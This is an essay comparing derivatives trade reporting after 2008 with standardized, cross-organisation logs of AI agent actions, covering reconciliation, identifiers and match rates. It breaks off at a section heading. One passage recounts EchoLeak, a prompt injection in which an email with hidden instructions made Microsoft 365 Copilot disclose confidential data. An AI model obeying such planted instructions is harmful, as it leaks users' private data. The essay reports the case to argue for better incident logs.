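# Lessons from derivatives trade reporting for standardized logs of AI agent actions

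## What trade repositories and AI agent logs record

A trade repository is a regulated database that receives reports of derivatives trades and passes them to public authorities. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of wheat. After the 2008 financial crisis, the governments of the G20, a forum of large economies, decided that every derivative agreed privately between two parties should be reported to a trade repository, so that supervisors could see who owed what to whom. Banks and other firms began reporting within a few years, but supervisors took far longer to make good use of the reports.

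An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, often over many steps, with limited human direction. Many companies that build or run agents already log what the agents do, and since 2023 researchers, companies and public bodies have proposed fuller and more uniform logs. A single action can pass through the systems of several organisations, each with its own log. An outsider who wants to reconstruct the action has to join those logs, and derivatives supervisors have worked on a similar task for more than a decade.

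### Who owed what to whom in 2008

Some derivatives are standard contracts that trade on exchanges. Over-the-counter (OTC) derivatives are contracts that two parties, called counterparties, negotiate privately. They make up almost 95% of the market, according to *What the EU is doing and why*, a European Commission web page on its derivatives rules. Before the reforms, usually only the two counterparties had any information about their contract. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 648/2012* (2012), known as EMIR, which made reporting compulsory in Europe, describes the result as a "complex web of interdependence" in which the nature and level of the risks are hard to identify.

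This kind of privacy does little harm while everyone pays what they owe. When a large firm fails, its counterparties lose the payments it owed them, and some may then be unable to pay their own debts. Outsiders who can't tell which firms are affected have reason to stop lending to any that might be. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that opaque balance sheets and the many connections between institutions worsened the panic of September 2008. The Financial Stability Board's *Making Derivatives Markets Safer* also lists weaknesses other than opacity: inadequate collateral, cumbersome processing, misconduct and uncoordinated handling of defaults.

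When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008, a central system already held records of one type of derivative, the credit default swap. The seller of such a swap promises to compensate the buyer if a named company fails to pay its debts. DTCC, a company that processes trades for the US financial industry, kept the records in its Trade Information Warehouse. Three days after the failure, Harrington (2008), in *Lehman collapse spurs call for credit clearinghouse*, reported that no one knew exactly how much Lehman's trading partners would lose, because no central exchange or system recorded the trades. That was an overstatement for credit default swaps. According to the trade publication A-Team Insight, rumours put the net liabilities on swaps that insured against Lehman's default above $400 billion, until DTCC published figures from the warehouse that contradicted them.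 Finextra's *DTCC closes out Lehman bankruptcy* reports that DTCC processed $72 billion of these swaps in October, and that about $5.2 billion remained to pay after it set off what each pair of firms owed each other.

Much of the gap came from counting gross positions instead of net exposure. A dealer that has sold $50 million of protection and bought $45 million has $95 million of contracts, but its net exposure is only $5 million. Chris Childs, a DTCC manager quoted in DTCC's *The Story of The Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation*, recalled that news reports had used gross numbers where net ones were needed. He also said that the warehouse existed at the time to handle payments and processing between the parties and had not been built for regulators. The episode is therefore good evidence that a central record can calm a market, but weaker evidence that a database designed for supervisors,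 covering every type of derivative and filled by thousands of firms, would work as well.

G20 leaders agreed at their Pittsburgh summit in September 2009 that firms should report OTC derivative contracts to databases called trade repositories. They also wanted standardised contracts to trade on exchanges or electronic platforms where appropriate, and to pass through central counterparties, which stand between buyer and seller and take over each side's obligations to the other. Contracts that did not pass through a central counterparty would carry higher capital requirements. The leaders' stated aims were to improve transparency, reduce risk to the financial system as a whole and protect against market abuse.

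The Financial Stability Board's *Implementing OTC Derivatives Market Reforms* (2010) said that trade data had to be comprehensive, uniform and reliable, and that data from more than one source had to be in a form that authorities could aggregate globally. The United States made reporting a legal duty in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and the EU did so in EMIR in 2012. Neither law was enough to make the data uniform. In *Speech by Commissioner Scott D. O'Malia*, O'Malia (2013) admitted on behalf of the responsible US agency that it could not analyse the first reports because their formats varied so much.

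### One swap, from agreement to supervisor

In a hypothetical example, an insurer in Munich has promised its customers fixed pensions, but its investments earn a variable interest rate. It therefore enters into an interest rate swap with a bank in Paris. For ten years, the bank will pay the insurer a fixed 3% a year on €100 million, and the insurer will pay the bank Euribor, a benchmark for short-term interest rates in euros, on the same sum. The €100 million, called the notional amount, never changes hands. In a year when Euribor is 2%, the bank owes €3 million and the insurer owes €2 million, so the bank pays the difference of €1 million. If Euribor rises to 4%, the insurer pays the bank €1 million.

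EU law requires both the bank and the insurer to report this trade (dual-sided reporting), while US rules require only one counterparty to report (single-sided reporting). The *2025 Report on quality and use of data* (2026) from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which supervises the EU's repositories, describes the path that an EU report now takes. Both counterparties must report the swap no later than one business day after they conclude it, and again whenever they change or end it. The insurer may pay another firm to report for it but remains legally responsible.

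The report has to follow a schema, which is the agreed list of fields in a record, with the meaning, format and allowed values of each. Without one, a clerk could enter the fixed rate as 3, as 0.03 or as 300 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), and a computer comparing them would find three different rates. Some of the fields hold identifiers, which are codes that each stand for exactly one thing. One identifier names the bank, another the insurer, and a third the trade itself, so that both reports carry the same code for the same swap. The counterparties send their reports as structured text files that conform to ISO 20022, an international standard for financial messages.

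When a report arrives, the repository first validates it with automatic checks that accept, flag or reject it. A report fails if it has no end date or if its end date comes before its start date. Because validation checks each report on its own, it can miss a wrong value in a report that is complete and well formed, such as when the bank's clerk types €10 million instead of €100 million.

To find that mistake, the repository also needs the insurer's report. It first pairs the two reports that describe the same trade, which is simple if both firms used the shared trade code. It then matches them by checking that their fields agree, and here the notional amounts differ by a factor of ten. Pairing, matching and correcting any differences are together called reconciliation. If the firms report under different trade codes, the repository cannot pair the reports, so nobody compares the amounts,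 and a supervisor who adds up the database will count two swaps instead of one. Matching reports can still be wrong, because both firms may have copied the same error from the same document.

The repository then provides the data in two main forms. A trade activity report lists every event in the life of each contract, and a trade state report gives the position of every open contract at the end of the day. By ESMA's count, the trade state report for the whole EU had 35 million records in 2025, and the repositories received 53 million new or updated records on an average day.

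Access depends on an authority's task. The French and German supervisors can see this swap because each oversees one of the counterparties. ESMA and the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the whole financial system, can see every trade. The EU's agency for energy regulators cannot see this swap because its access covers only derivatives on energy and emission allowances. From the record, the German supervisor can work out that a rise in Euribor to 5% would cost the insurer €2 million a year on this contract, and can repeat the calculation for each of the insurer's other swaps.

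### One freight order, three organisations

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in the report of an international scientific meeting in Singapore, define AI agents as systems that autonomously plan and act to accomplish complex goals. Most current agents are built around a language model, which on its own only produces text. To act, the model writes a request in a fixed format, known as a tool call, and ordinary program code passes the request to another program and returns the reply. A tool call may send an email, search a database or make a payment. The model receives the reply and writes its next request, and this repeats until the task is finished or something stops it.

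Suppose company A makes furniture and uses an agent to arrange deliveries. Company A is the agent's deployer, the organisation that uses the agent and on whose behalf it acts. A manager tells the agent to get four pallets from Rotterdam to Milan by Friday for no more than €2,000. The agent contacts company B, a haulier whose own agent handles bookings. B's agent offers an express service, A's agent accepts, and B's agent charges €2,400 to A's account through company C's payment service. On Monday the manager finds the charge and wants to know how it happened.

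The manager passed authority for that payment to A's agent, which passed it to B's agent, which passed it to C's service. This sequence is the delegation chain. Each company also has action records, which are structured log entries for single actions, but only for actions on its own systems.

| Company | What its log contains | What its log lacks |
|---|---|---|
| A (furniture maker) | The manager's instruction, the €2,000 limit, A's agent's working notes, the messages between the two agents | How B's agent set the price; what C checked before it paid |
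| B (haulier) | The messages between the two agents, the price calculation, the tool call to C | The manager's instruction, and the limit if A's agent never mentioned it |
| C (payment service) | The tool call from B's agent, the account, the amount, the time, the result of C's checks | The goods, the agreed price, and whether anyone at A approved it |

Each log can look in order. C received a valid payment request, and B's agent made an offer and got a clear acceptance. A's log contains the limit and the messages, so A can see whether B's agent quoted €2,400 before the acceptance. If the messages show a lower price, A cannot tell from its log whether B's agent added a surcharge afterwards or C took the wrong sum. To find out, someone has to compare A's log with B's and then check the sum against C's.

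Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, say a full activity log contains the instructions, any outside material the model took in, its reasoning traces (the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts), its actions, and details such as times and identifiers. Developers and deployers hold this information, and they may be slow to hand it over because much of it is private or commercially sensitive. Users hold other information, such as which accounts they let the agent access. A few facts may not appear in any agent log. For example, the log of an agent that uses a web browser may not show that someone accepted a website's data policy in an earlier session.

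Ezell and colleagues give the real example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant disclose confidential data, and Microsoft fixed the flaw. The public notices describe what the attack did but omit the logs and system documents that would explain why the assistant complied, so outsiders can only list possible causes. Microsoft at least had the missing evidence in one place, because the case involved only its own product.

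When several organisations are involved, it is unclear even who is responsible for the joined record. Bengio and colleagues want every action to be traceable to a particular agent, the person or organisation it acted for, and the permission it had been given. They make the operator of the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates a group of agents, responsible for keeping logs coherent across organisations. That works where one company has set up the whole group. In the freight order, however, A runs one agent, B runs another, C runs an ordinary payment service, and nobody coordinates the three.

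### The same problem in both cases

In both the swap and the freight order, several organisations record the same event, and an outsider has to put the records together. The vocabulary of trade reporting fits agent logs fairly well. A schema for action records would specify whether "amount" includes tax and whether times are local or universal. Validation would reject a record that doesn't name the deployer. The counterpart of the trade code would be a shared action identifier, a code that every organisation involved records for the same agent action. Without one, an investigator has to match the logs of B and C by amount and time, which is guesswork if B sent C two hundred charges that hour.

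Matching transfers less well to agent logs. The bank and the insurer report the same terms, so each report can be used to check nearly everything in the other. An investigator can compare the three freight logs in only a few fields, mainly the amount, the time and the messages between the agents. The reasoning of B's agent appears only in B's log, so there is no other record to check it against for errors or deletions.

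The comparison between trade reporting and agent logs therefore still needs testing, and few sources seem to make it directly. Ezell and colleagues, for example, take their models from aviation, healthcare and industrial safety, where formal systems gather evidence about accidents and near misses. Those fields offer more lessons about finding causes. Trade reporting is the closer precedent for routine, standardized recording, because firms report each trade before anyone knows whether it will matter, and competitors have to describe it in the same terms. It also had an advantage that agent logs may lack, because the two parties to a swap have normally agreed on the contract's terms before either of them reports it. In the freight order, the parties may dispute whether A's agent ever agreed to pay €2,400.

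## 2009 to 2014: reporting begins without a common format

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 ordered the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which supervises most US swaps, to set consistent standards specifying the data that firms must report for each swap. The agency's first reporting rule, *Swap Data Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (2012), listed the minimum terms to report for each broad type of swap but set no format for them. Each repository could accept data in any format, as long as it could pass the data on in a form acceptable to the CFTC.

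The text of the rule suggests that the CFTC left this gap deliberately, although Scott O'Malia, one of the agency's five commissioners, later blamed it on haste. A group of commercial energy firms had asked for one common standard, which they expected to reduce costs and errors, while DTCC wanted repositories to have flexibility. The CFTC rejected a uniform format because some firms would have had to change working systems. Existing repositories had also told the agency that they could convert several formats into one "without undue difficulty, delay, or cost". The agency worried that a format fixed in 2012 would become outdated, and it expected repositories to compete for customers by accepting more formats.

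A joint study by the CFTC and the US securities regulator had already found that computers could describe derivatives in a common form (CFTC, 2011), so technology was not the main obstacle. However, FindKnowDo's *Publication of Joint Study on the Feasibility of Mandating Algorithmic Descriptions* (2011) notes that this would first require universal identifiers. Some complex swaps were also harder to describe. ISDA, the derivatives industry's trade association, asked for relief from having to report fields that firms could not represent electronically, and cited an estimate that the relief would cover less than 5% of OTC derivatives.

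The 2012 rule also allowed two ways to report changes to a swap. A firm could send a copy of all the main terms every day, or it could send a message only when a term changed, such as when the notional amount was reduced. A supervisor could read the current terms from the latest daily copy, but if a firm sent only changes, the supervisor had to apply every past change in order to work out the current terms.

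### The London Whale test

Dealers began reporting interest rate and credit index swaps at the end of 2012. Less than three months later, O'Malia told an audience of financial lawyers that CFTC staff could not find the "London Whale" in the reported data (O'Malia, 2013, *CFTC's Implementation of Dodd-Frank*).

"The London Whale" was the nickname of a trader at JPMorgan Chase, and soon of his trades too. He worked in the London branch of the office that invested the bank's spare deposits. The office had built up an enormous position in credit default swaps on indices, which insure against defaults across a basket of companies, and the bank lost about $6.2 billion on it in 2012. The trades were large enough to move market prices, and rival traders noticed. Newspapers wrote about them in April 2012, about a month before JPMorgan disclosed any losses.

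This was a fair test because the CFTC wanted the data to spot large positions that could destabilise the market. The London Whale's position was very large, a single bank held it, and it consisted of a type of swap that dealers had to report from the start. If the staff could not find it when they knew the bank and the product, they had little chance of finding a position that nobody had told them about.

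JPMorgan built most of the position before reporting began, which weakens the test. A separate CFTC rule covered swaps made between the passage of the Dodd-Frank Act and the start of live reporting, so these trades belonged in the repositories too. O'Malia did not say whether the bank had already reported them, and missing reports may explain part of the failure. He blamed the formats, both in the speech and in his evidence to Congress that July (O'Malia, 2013, *Testimony of the Honorable Scott D. O'Malia*). More than 70 dealers were reporting, each using the names and conventions of its own internal systems, so he expected more than 70 formats for every type of swap.

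### The same swap in three formats

In a hypothetical example, a pension fund agrees the same swap with three dealers on the same day. Each contract has a notional amount of $50 million, exchanges a fixed rate for three-month dollar Libor (then the main benchmark for lending between banks) and ends on 5 April 2018. US rules require the dealer to report, so the CFTC gets one report from each dealer.

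| Field | Dealer A | Dealer B | Dealer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| End date | 04/05/2018 | 05/04/2018 | 2018-04-05 |
| Notional amount | 50000000 | 50 | 50000 |
| Floating rate | USD-LIBOR-BBA | US0003M | 3M Libor |

Suppose a fund has a $50 million swap with each of three dealers. Dealer A reports the amount in dollars, B in millions and C in thousands. A supervisor who adds up the reported numbers gets 50,050,050 and concludes that the fund has about $50 million of swaps instead of $150 million. If the supervisor's program treats every amount as millions, A's swap becomes $50 trillion, an error large enough that someone would notice it.

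The dates cause an error that is harder to notice. A program that expects the month first reads B's end date of 5 April as 4 May, so a search for swaps that end in April 2018 misses it. The program would stop at a date such as 25 April, because there is no 25th month, but it accepts dates up to the 12th of a month without warning. A supervisor who sorts the swaps by floating rate also finds three small positions in what look like three different rates, when the fund has one large position in a single rate.

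Each dealer has followed its own conventions correctly, and a check of any single report would find a plausible date, a positive number and the name of a rate. To combine the reports, someone has to write a conversion rule for each field and each dealer. With 70 dealers and 30 fields, that could mean 2,100 rules, any of which may fail when a dealer updates its software. The companies in the freight order could have the same problem if the haulier logs a price as 2,400 euros and the payment service logs it as 240,000 cents.

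### Formats, fields and capacity

A common format would have prevented these errors, but not two other problems that O'Malia described in his speeches: firms had to report too many fields, and the CFTC could not process the data it received.

By his account, the rules required more than a thousand fields for each swap, and many arrived empty. An empty field is hard to interpret because it may not apply to that swap, or the dealer may not know the value, may have forgotten to enter it, or may have had permission to leave it out. By July 2013, CFTC staff had issued more than 100 letters in which they agreed not to recommend action against firms that missed particular requirements, and O'Malia complained that such letters left unexplained gaps in the data. The gaps would have remained even if every dealer had used the same format. A shorter list of fields, with a code for why a value is missing,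 would have helped more.

The CFTC's computers were a separate weakness. O'Malia said in March 2013 that every program crashed when it tried to load the data, although only thousands of swaps arrived each day. He blamed the number of fields, but poor software was probably at least as much to blame, because an ordinary database at the time could handle 5,000 swaps with 1,000 fields each, or five million values. He also told Congress that the CFTC had failed to make investment in technology a top priority.

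A year later the staff could look at the data, but only slowly. O'Malia (2014), in *Disruptive Data*, described four repositories with separate portals and no single database covering them all. To study a set of swaps, an employee had to visit each portal, request a report and scroll through 200 or more columns for each swap. (The earlier figure of a thousand probably counted something else, since he did not mention any large cut in the number of fields.) The repositories also validated reports inconsistently, which made it harder to combine their data. The CFTC's weekly summary of the swaps market took two economists working full time.

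One repository estimated that it handled 60 million messages a week. Messages far outnumbered new trades because a single swap can produce one every day for years. O'Malia attributed much of the trouble to the lack of data standards, but separate portals and manual searches would have slowed the staff even with perfect reports.

The divisions also hid risk. In *Discussion Topic* (2014), the Office of Financial Research, a research unit of the US Treasury, cites O'Malia's complaint that the CFTC could not compare swaps that went through central counterparties with those that did not. A supervisor who sees only one of these groups can badly misjudge a bank's exposure, because a position in one may offset or add to a position in the other.

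### The case for starting quickly

The CFTC's chairman, Gary Gensler, took a more favourable view in the transcript of the agency's *Technology Advisory Committee Meeting* (2013). He said that the repositories held swaps with a notional value of $410 trillion, with no double counting, and that the public could see the price and size of each new swap, sometimes after a delay. About half of the interest rate swaps in the repositories had gone through central counterparties, compared with 21% of the market at the end of 2008. Gensler agreed that the agency still had to make the data reliable and accessible. His figures suggest that even untidy data had some use. However, a total for the whole market is easier to produce than one bank's position, which requires names, products and amounts to match across dealers.

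The CFTC had other reasons not to wait for thorough standards. A repository may never recover records that nobody kept, although it can convert untidy ones later. Global codes for firms, trades and products did not yet exist, and the CFTC expected its rule to be perhaps the first in the world to meet the G20's commitment on reporting. Waiting might have meant a very long delay, since the CFTC adopted its rewritten reporting rules, *Swap Data Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (2020), eight years after the first ones.

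But the early start made later changes harder. In 2012 the CFTC rejected a common format, partly to spare firms from changing their existing systems. By 2013 firms had built new systems to meet the reporting rules, and trade associations warned that changing the fields would disrupt firms' work on the remaining deadlines. O'Malia argued that the agency should have based its rules on standards. The CFTC could probably have had most of the benefits of both an early start and a common format by starting on the same day but requiring one date format, one unit for amounts and a fixed list of names for common rates. These requirements would have prevented every error in the pension fund example. Companies that already log their agents' actions in their own formats face a similar choice, and switching to a common format costs more as they build more software around those logs.

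### The first repair

On 30 April 2013, O'Malia asked CFTC staff and the three repositories then operating to go through the data field by field until it was consistent (O'Malia, 2013, *Opening Statement of Commissioner Scott D. O'Malia*). In August the staff released guidance on the first 30 or so fields for credit default swaps. They planned to cover three more groups of about 30 fields each, and then do similar work on interest rate swaps.

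John Rogers, who ran the CFTC's data and technology office, explained the method at the September meeting. For each field, his staff told the repositories why they needed it, and the two sides agreed on what it meant and how to represent it. They then worked out whether each repository had to change anything, and by when. The staff left the choice of computer language for the messages until later because they cared more about what the fields meant. That order made sense, because two firms can use the same computer language and still mean different things by "amount". The Office of Financial Research's *Data and Technology Subcommittee* (2013) had pointed out in August that no standard defined the meaning of the data dealers had to report.

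Rogers's team focused more on the data that the repositories gave to the CFTC than on the data that the dealers gave to the repositories. It was easier to reach agreement with three repositories than with more than 70 dealers. But a repository can convert dealer B's "50" correctly only if it knows that B reports in millions.

Bruce Tupper, who managed one of the repositories, admitted at the same meeting that they had concentrated on collecting data and had neglected the output. Until then they had dealt mainly with the CFTC's lawyers and had never really talked to the economists and analysts who would use the data. Once they did, the analysts could explain how they wanted to search and combine the records, which they could have done before any dealer sent its first report.

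The repair began with credit default swaps, a small part of the market. By Gensler's figures, interest rate swaps made up $360 to $370 trillion of the $410 trillion in the repositories, and credit default swaps were only part of the rest. Rogers had started with one type of swap to avoid long discussions about how each field differed between types, which was sensible but left most of the market for later. In March 2014 O'Malia said the CFTC still struggled to measure the risks that the most important financial firms were taking. The agency had set up a working group in January, and in March it put about 70 questions to the public in its *Review of Swap Data Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (2014). The EU had begun its own dual-sided reporting on 12 February.

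## 2014 to 2021: two reports of the same trade that did not match

From 12 February 2014, both counterparties to a derivatives trade in the EU had to report it. The rule covered exchange-traded derivatives, which the US reporting rules left out, according to A-Team Insight. Each report had more than 80 fields. Firms had little time to prepare, as McKenzie's *Trade reporting* notes that the first repositories registered only 90 days before the start. By May 2015, six repositories were processing more than 300 million reports a week, according to Euromoney's *European regulators battle with derivatives reporting*.

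ESMA's *EMIR and SFTR data quality report 2020* (2021) explains that the second report of a trade serves as a check on the first. The CFTC's single-sided rule spared the dealer's customers the cost of a reporting system and let supervisors add up the reports without counting any swap twice. The EU's two reports gave supervisors more evidence about each trade, but only if the repositories could match them.

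### How repositories reconcile two reports

Suppose the bank in Paris and the insurer in Munich from the earlier example report their €100 million swap to two different repositories, X and Y. Before anyone can compare the reports, three codes in them have to agree: the trade code, called the Unique Transaction Identifier (UTI), and the codes for the two firms, which are normally global Legal Entity Identifiers (LEIs). ESMA's *Technical standards on reporting, data quality, data access and registration* (2020) describes the process, which works like this for the swap:

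1. X searches its own database for a report from the insurer with the same UTI and the same two parties. If both firms had reported to X, it could compare the reports immediately.
2. X finds nothing, so it looks for the report at the other repositories. Y has it, and the two repositories have now paired the reports.
3. X and Y exchange the terms of the swap and compare them field by field. Some fields must be identical. In others, such as the time of the trade, the repositories accept small differences, called tolerances.
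4. The repositories tell the bank and the insurer which fields disagree, and give them both values. If the bank reported €10 million and the insurer €100 million, each firm sees both amounts.
5. The firms work out which amount is right, and the one that made the mistake sends a correction. The repositories then compare the reports again.

The repositories do not decide which firm is right. ESMA declined to set a deadline for corrections because firms already had a duty to report correctly. The UK's later version of the procedure, in the FCA's *EMIRR 2.3 Reconciliation of data by trade repositories*, has a repository try again to match the reports on the next working day and stop 30 days after the trade has ended.

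A firm that has not reported at all is harder to reach. Many respondents to ESMA's consultation wanted repositories to send "alleged trade" reports, which would tell a firm that someone else had reported a trade with it. ESMA refused, partly because some of those firms might have no account with a repository.

The 2020 standards took effect only in 2024. When reporting began, ESMA had no legal power to prescribe how repositories reconciled reports, so each repository chose its own procedures, timetable and tolerances. If one repository allowed trade times to differ by up to an hour and another by only a minute, the same two reports could match under the first's rules and fail under the second's. ESMA says these inconsistencies contributed to a large backlog of unreconciled trades, and that authorities and firms had to run costly extra checks to find out how bad the problem was.

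### Reports without a partner

Four months after reporting began, the head of one repository told a conference that only 30% of OTC reports could be matched with the other side's report in another repository. For exchange-traded derivatives the figure was 3%, according to Risk.net's *Just 3% of some futures reports can be matched*, which blamed a lack of identifiers. Rundle, in *Reporting for Duty*, attributes the problem to both sides of a trade creating a UTI, so that the same trade had two. The two firms need a rule about who creates the UTI, and a way to pass it on before the next day's deadline. A global standard for this came later.

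*The challenges of standardisation and aggregation of EMIR data in Europe*, by Fache Rousová, Osiewicz and Skrzypczyński of the European Central Bank (ECB), also describes the opposite fault, in which too many reports shared a UTI. A trade should have at most two open reports, but more than 30,000 UTIs at first appeared on three or more. That number fell to about 300 by the end of 2014. The reporting firm's own code was in the official LEI database for 99% of trades, but the code it gave for the other party was there for only about 75%, because firms did not always know their partner's LEI.

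Two firms can also disagree about how many trades they have. A bank that buys the same futures contract a thousand times may report a thousand trades, while the central counterparty adds them together and reports one position. In ESMA's data for 2020, the numbers of open derivatives that pairs of firms reported against each other differed by 2.5 to 3 million, or 5.3% to 7.4% of the derivatives that repositories should have been able to reconcile.

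ESMA looked for cases in which firm A reported open trades with firm B, but B reported none with A. On a typical day in 2020 it found 3.2 to 3.7 million missing reports, or 8% to 9% of the reconcilable total. In some cases B had broken the rules. In others, A had reported more than it needed to, or the two firms' countries defined a derivative differently. The estimate doesn't include reports that were missing because B reported only some of its trades with A.

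Better software could do little about most of the unmatched reports. Skrzypczynski and Pérez-Duarte (2018), in *Two is company, three’s a crowd*, tried to pair reports at the ECB without relying on the UTI. Their program grouped reports that had the same parties, asset class, contract type, clearing status and execution date. Within each group, it measured how much the remaining fields differed, giving more weight to reliable and distinctive fields. They tuned the program on reports that the UTI had already paired. It found a perfect match for 49% of the reports in that sample and an acceptable one for another 28%. Among the unpaired reports, it found a perfect or acceptable match for only about 3% and no match for 93%.

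That does not mean that 93% of the partners failed to report. In the unpaired sample, 37% of trades were with parties from outside the EU and 19% were with private individuals, so there was usually no second report to find. Another 39% remained unexplained, and Skrzypczynski and Pérez-Duarte suggest that these were missing or invalid reports. Their method may also have missed some partners' reports. If the insurer entered the wrong execution date, the program would have put its report in a different group from the bank's and never compared the two.

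### Why 86% and 53% are not comparable

Pairing appeared to improve quickly after 2016. According to ESMA, the average pairing rate across repositories rose from 55% in November 2016 to 87% a year later. Wilkes (2019), in *Pairing and matching rates EMIR*, requested the latest figures under freedom of information rules, and ESMA replied that the averages for February 2019 were 86% for pairing and 40% for matching. Risk.net's *Data reveals Emir swaps report matching rates at 40%* said the 40% figure was probably the first official matching rate that ESMA had disclosed.

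ESMA did not say in its reply what the 40% was a percentage of. If it was a share of all reports, just under half of the paired reports matched. If it was a share of paired reports, about 34% of all reports both paired and matched. A-Team Insight's *EMIR and MiFID Transaction Reporting Challenges Continue to Trouble Firms and Regulators* notes that some firms pay their counterparty to report for them, and that when one firm writes both reports, they should match perfectly. If the 40% included such reports, the rate for independently written ones was even lower.

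ESMA's report on 2020 gave a pairing rate of 53%, up from about 40% earlier in the year. Nearly half of the reports, some 20 million, were unpaired. The 53% and the earlier 86% measure different things, so the gap between them does not show a collapse in pairing.

| Date | Rate | Reports counted | Who did the pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | 87% paired | Newly reported trades | Repositories |
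| February 2019 | 86% paired, 40% matched | Probably newly reported trades | Repositories |
| End of 2020 | 53% paired | All open derivatives that should have two reports | ESMA, in a simulation |
| 2021 | About 60% paired | The same, after UK firms had left | ESMA, in a simulation |

The most important difference is whether a pairing rate covers only new trades or all open ones. An interest rate swap can stay open for decades, so a trade from 2014 with two different UTIs can lower the rate for open trades for years. Suppose repositories have 10 million old reports, of which 40% are paired, and receive 1 million new ones, of which 86% are paired. The rate for all reports is then only 44%. In real data, Skrzypczynski and Pérez-Duarte found that the odds of pairing for trades from 2013 or earlier were about a quarter of those for trades from June 2018, after allowing for differences such as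 the type of contract.

The earlier figures were also averages across repositories. A simple average gives a small repository as much influence as one with fifty times as many reports, and ESMA did not say in its reply to Wilkes whether it had weighted the averages by repository size.

The 53% is a share of reports, not trades. ESMA counted each side's report separately, so the 53% that paired, about 22.5 million reports, covered roughly 11 million trades. The 20 million unpaired reports could represent anywhere from 10 million trades, if both sides reported under different UTIs, to 20 million, if only one side reported. The share of trades with two paired reports was therefore between 36% and 53%.

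The 2021 rate of about 60%, from ESMA's next annual report, is also not directly comparable with earlier rates. UK firms had held about half of all open contracts, and after Brexit they no longer reported in the EU. A trade between a French bank and a British one then needed only one EU report, so it no longer counted toward the rate.

There was no regular series of matching rates. In 2021 Tunstead, in *SFTR pairing and matching rates*, asked for the rates from November 2020 to February 2021. ESMA pointed to its published pairing figures and said it had no internal document with the rest of the rates.

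### How 98% agreement can produce a 40% match rate

Two reports match only if every compared field agrees, so even a small error rate per field can leave many pairs unmatched. Suppose repositories compare 50 fields, and the two reports agree on each one with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The probability that all 50 agree is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. If the probability per field is 0.98, it falls to 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%.

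The calculation also works in reverse. According to A-Team Insight, ESMA specified 47 critical fields for matching. If 40% of pairs agreed on all 47, and errors were independent, the average field agreed about 98% of the time. A supervisor could therefore misread a 40% match rate as meaning that most of the data were wrong.

But errors are not independent. In 100 pairs of reports with 50 fields each, average agreement of 99% means that 50 of the 5,000 field comparisons disagree. If each disagreement falls in a different pair, half of the pairs match. If all 50 fall in one pair, because one firm reported the wrong type of contract and filled in every field accordingly, 99 of the 100 pairs match. Independence gives a match rate of about 60%, which is one possibility between these extremes.

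Errors can also be concentrated in one field. If 49 fields always agree and the fiftieth agrees in only 40% of pairs, the match rate is 40%, and one clearer instruction could raise it to 100%. Fache Rousová and colleagues identified the buyer and seller field as a plausible source of such errors. Both sides of an interest rate swap make payments and neither is obviously the buyer, so firms had to choose which side to report as the buyer, and two firms could easily choose differently.

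ISDA's *Why streamlining of transaction reporting by adoption of Single Sided Reporting* argues that in many mismatches, firms describe the same trade differently but its economic terms are the same. That is probably true of many fields. Valuations can also differ for a good reason, since each firm may use its own model to estimate what a swap is worth. However, even when both reports were in the same repository, Fache Rousová and colleagues also found significant disagreements about prices and notional amounts, which supervisors use to calculate who owes what to whom.

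A single match rate does not show whether reports differ harmlessly in their timestamps or tenfold in the notional amount. Separate agreement rates for each field and each firm are more useful. In the ECB data, the ten firms with the most unpaired reports accounted for about 53% of them, and one firm alone for almost a quarter. A supervisor who knows this can call that firm instead of writing new rules for everyone. The same breakdown would help with the freight order, where a two-second difference between the logs of B and C matters much less than a difference of €400.

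### What a second report can reveal

A repository can find some errors from a single report, such as outdated valuations, by checking the dates. ESMA found between 4 and 11 million open derivatives, depending on the date, whose last valuation was more than a month old, although the larger firms had to update valuations daily. Hundreds of thousands had valuations from 2015 to 2018, and some of these were probably "dead" trades that firms had ended but never removed.

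If only one party reports each trade, a database looks the same whether a firm made no trades or failed to report them. The other party's report exposes the gap. After Brexit, detected non-reporting fell from 8% or 9% to less than 5%. ESMA explained that UK firms no longer had to report, so fewer trades had a second report that could expose a missing one. Some of the fall therefore reflected a loss of evidence rather than better reporting. In the freight order, if B deleted a payment request from its log, the log might look fine on its own, but C's record of the request would show that it was incomplete.

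The second report can also expose a wrong value, but only if the two firms prepare their reports separately. ISDA notes that the two reports will always match when one counterparty supplies the terms for both. If neither firm reports a trade, nothing in the repositories shows that it exists.

Until the repositories can pair the reports, however, two-sided reporting makes even simple totals uncertain. Fache Rousová and colleagues had to calculate low, middle and high estimates for the size of the market in credit derivatives. Suppose a repository has €100 billion of paired trades and €60 billion of unpaired reports between European firms. The low estimate ignores the unpaired reports and gives €100 billion. The middle estimate assumes that both reports of each unpaired trade are in the data, so it counts half of the €60 billion and gives €130 billion. The high estimate assumes that the other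 firms never reported, so it counts all of the €60 billion and gives €160 billion. Single-sided reporting would produce one total, but nobody would know how many trades it left out.

ISDA says supervisors do not need the second report because other checks already keep the two firms' records consistent. Counterparties must confirm their trades with each other and regularly compare their portfolios. They also exchange collateral and payments, so a wrong amount soon costs someone money. ISDA adds that payments fail far less often than reports fail to match. This is good evidence that the firms' own books agree, but weaker evidence about what they send to the repositories, because a dealer can have the right amount in its books and still report $50 million as 50.

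Chris Dingley of Abide Financial, a reporting services company, suggested in Markets Media's *Esma holds firm on double sided reporting* that the real test would come when countries with single-sided reporting had to check the accuracy of their data. The EU could at least calculate that only 40% of reports matched. With one report per trade, supervisors have no matching rate and have to compare the reports with something else, such as the firms' own books, to find out how many are wrong.

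## 2012 to 2024: identifiers for firms, trades and products

A worldwide total is harder to produce than a European one, because the supervisor has to combine reports that firms made under many countries' rules. In September 2014, the Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2014) counted 25 trade repositories in 11 jurisdictions that were operating or had announced that they would. It called three global identifiers critical for combining their data: the LEI for firms, the UTI for trades and the UPI for types of derivative. Only the LEI existed at the time.

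### Why a total needs three codes

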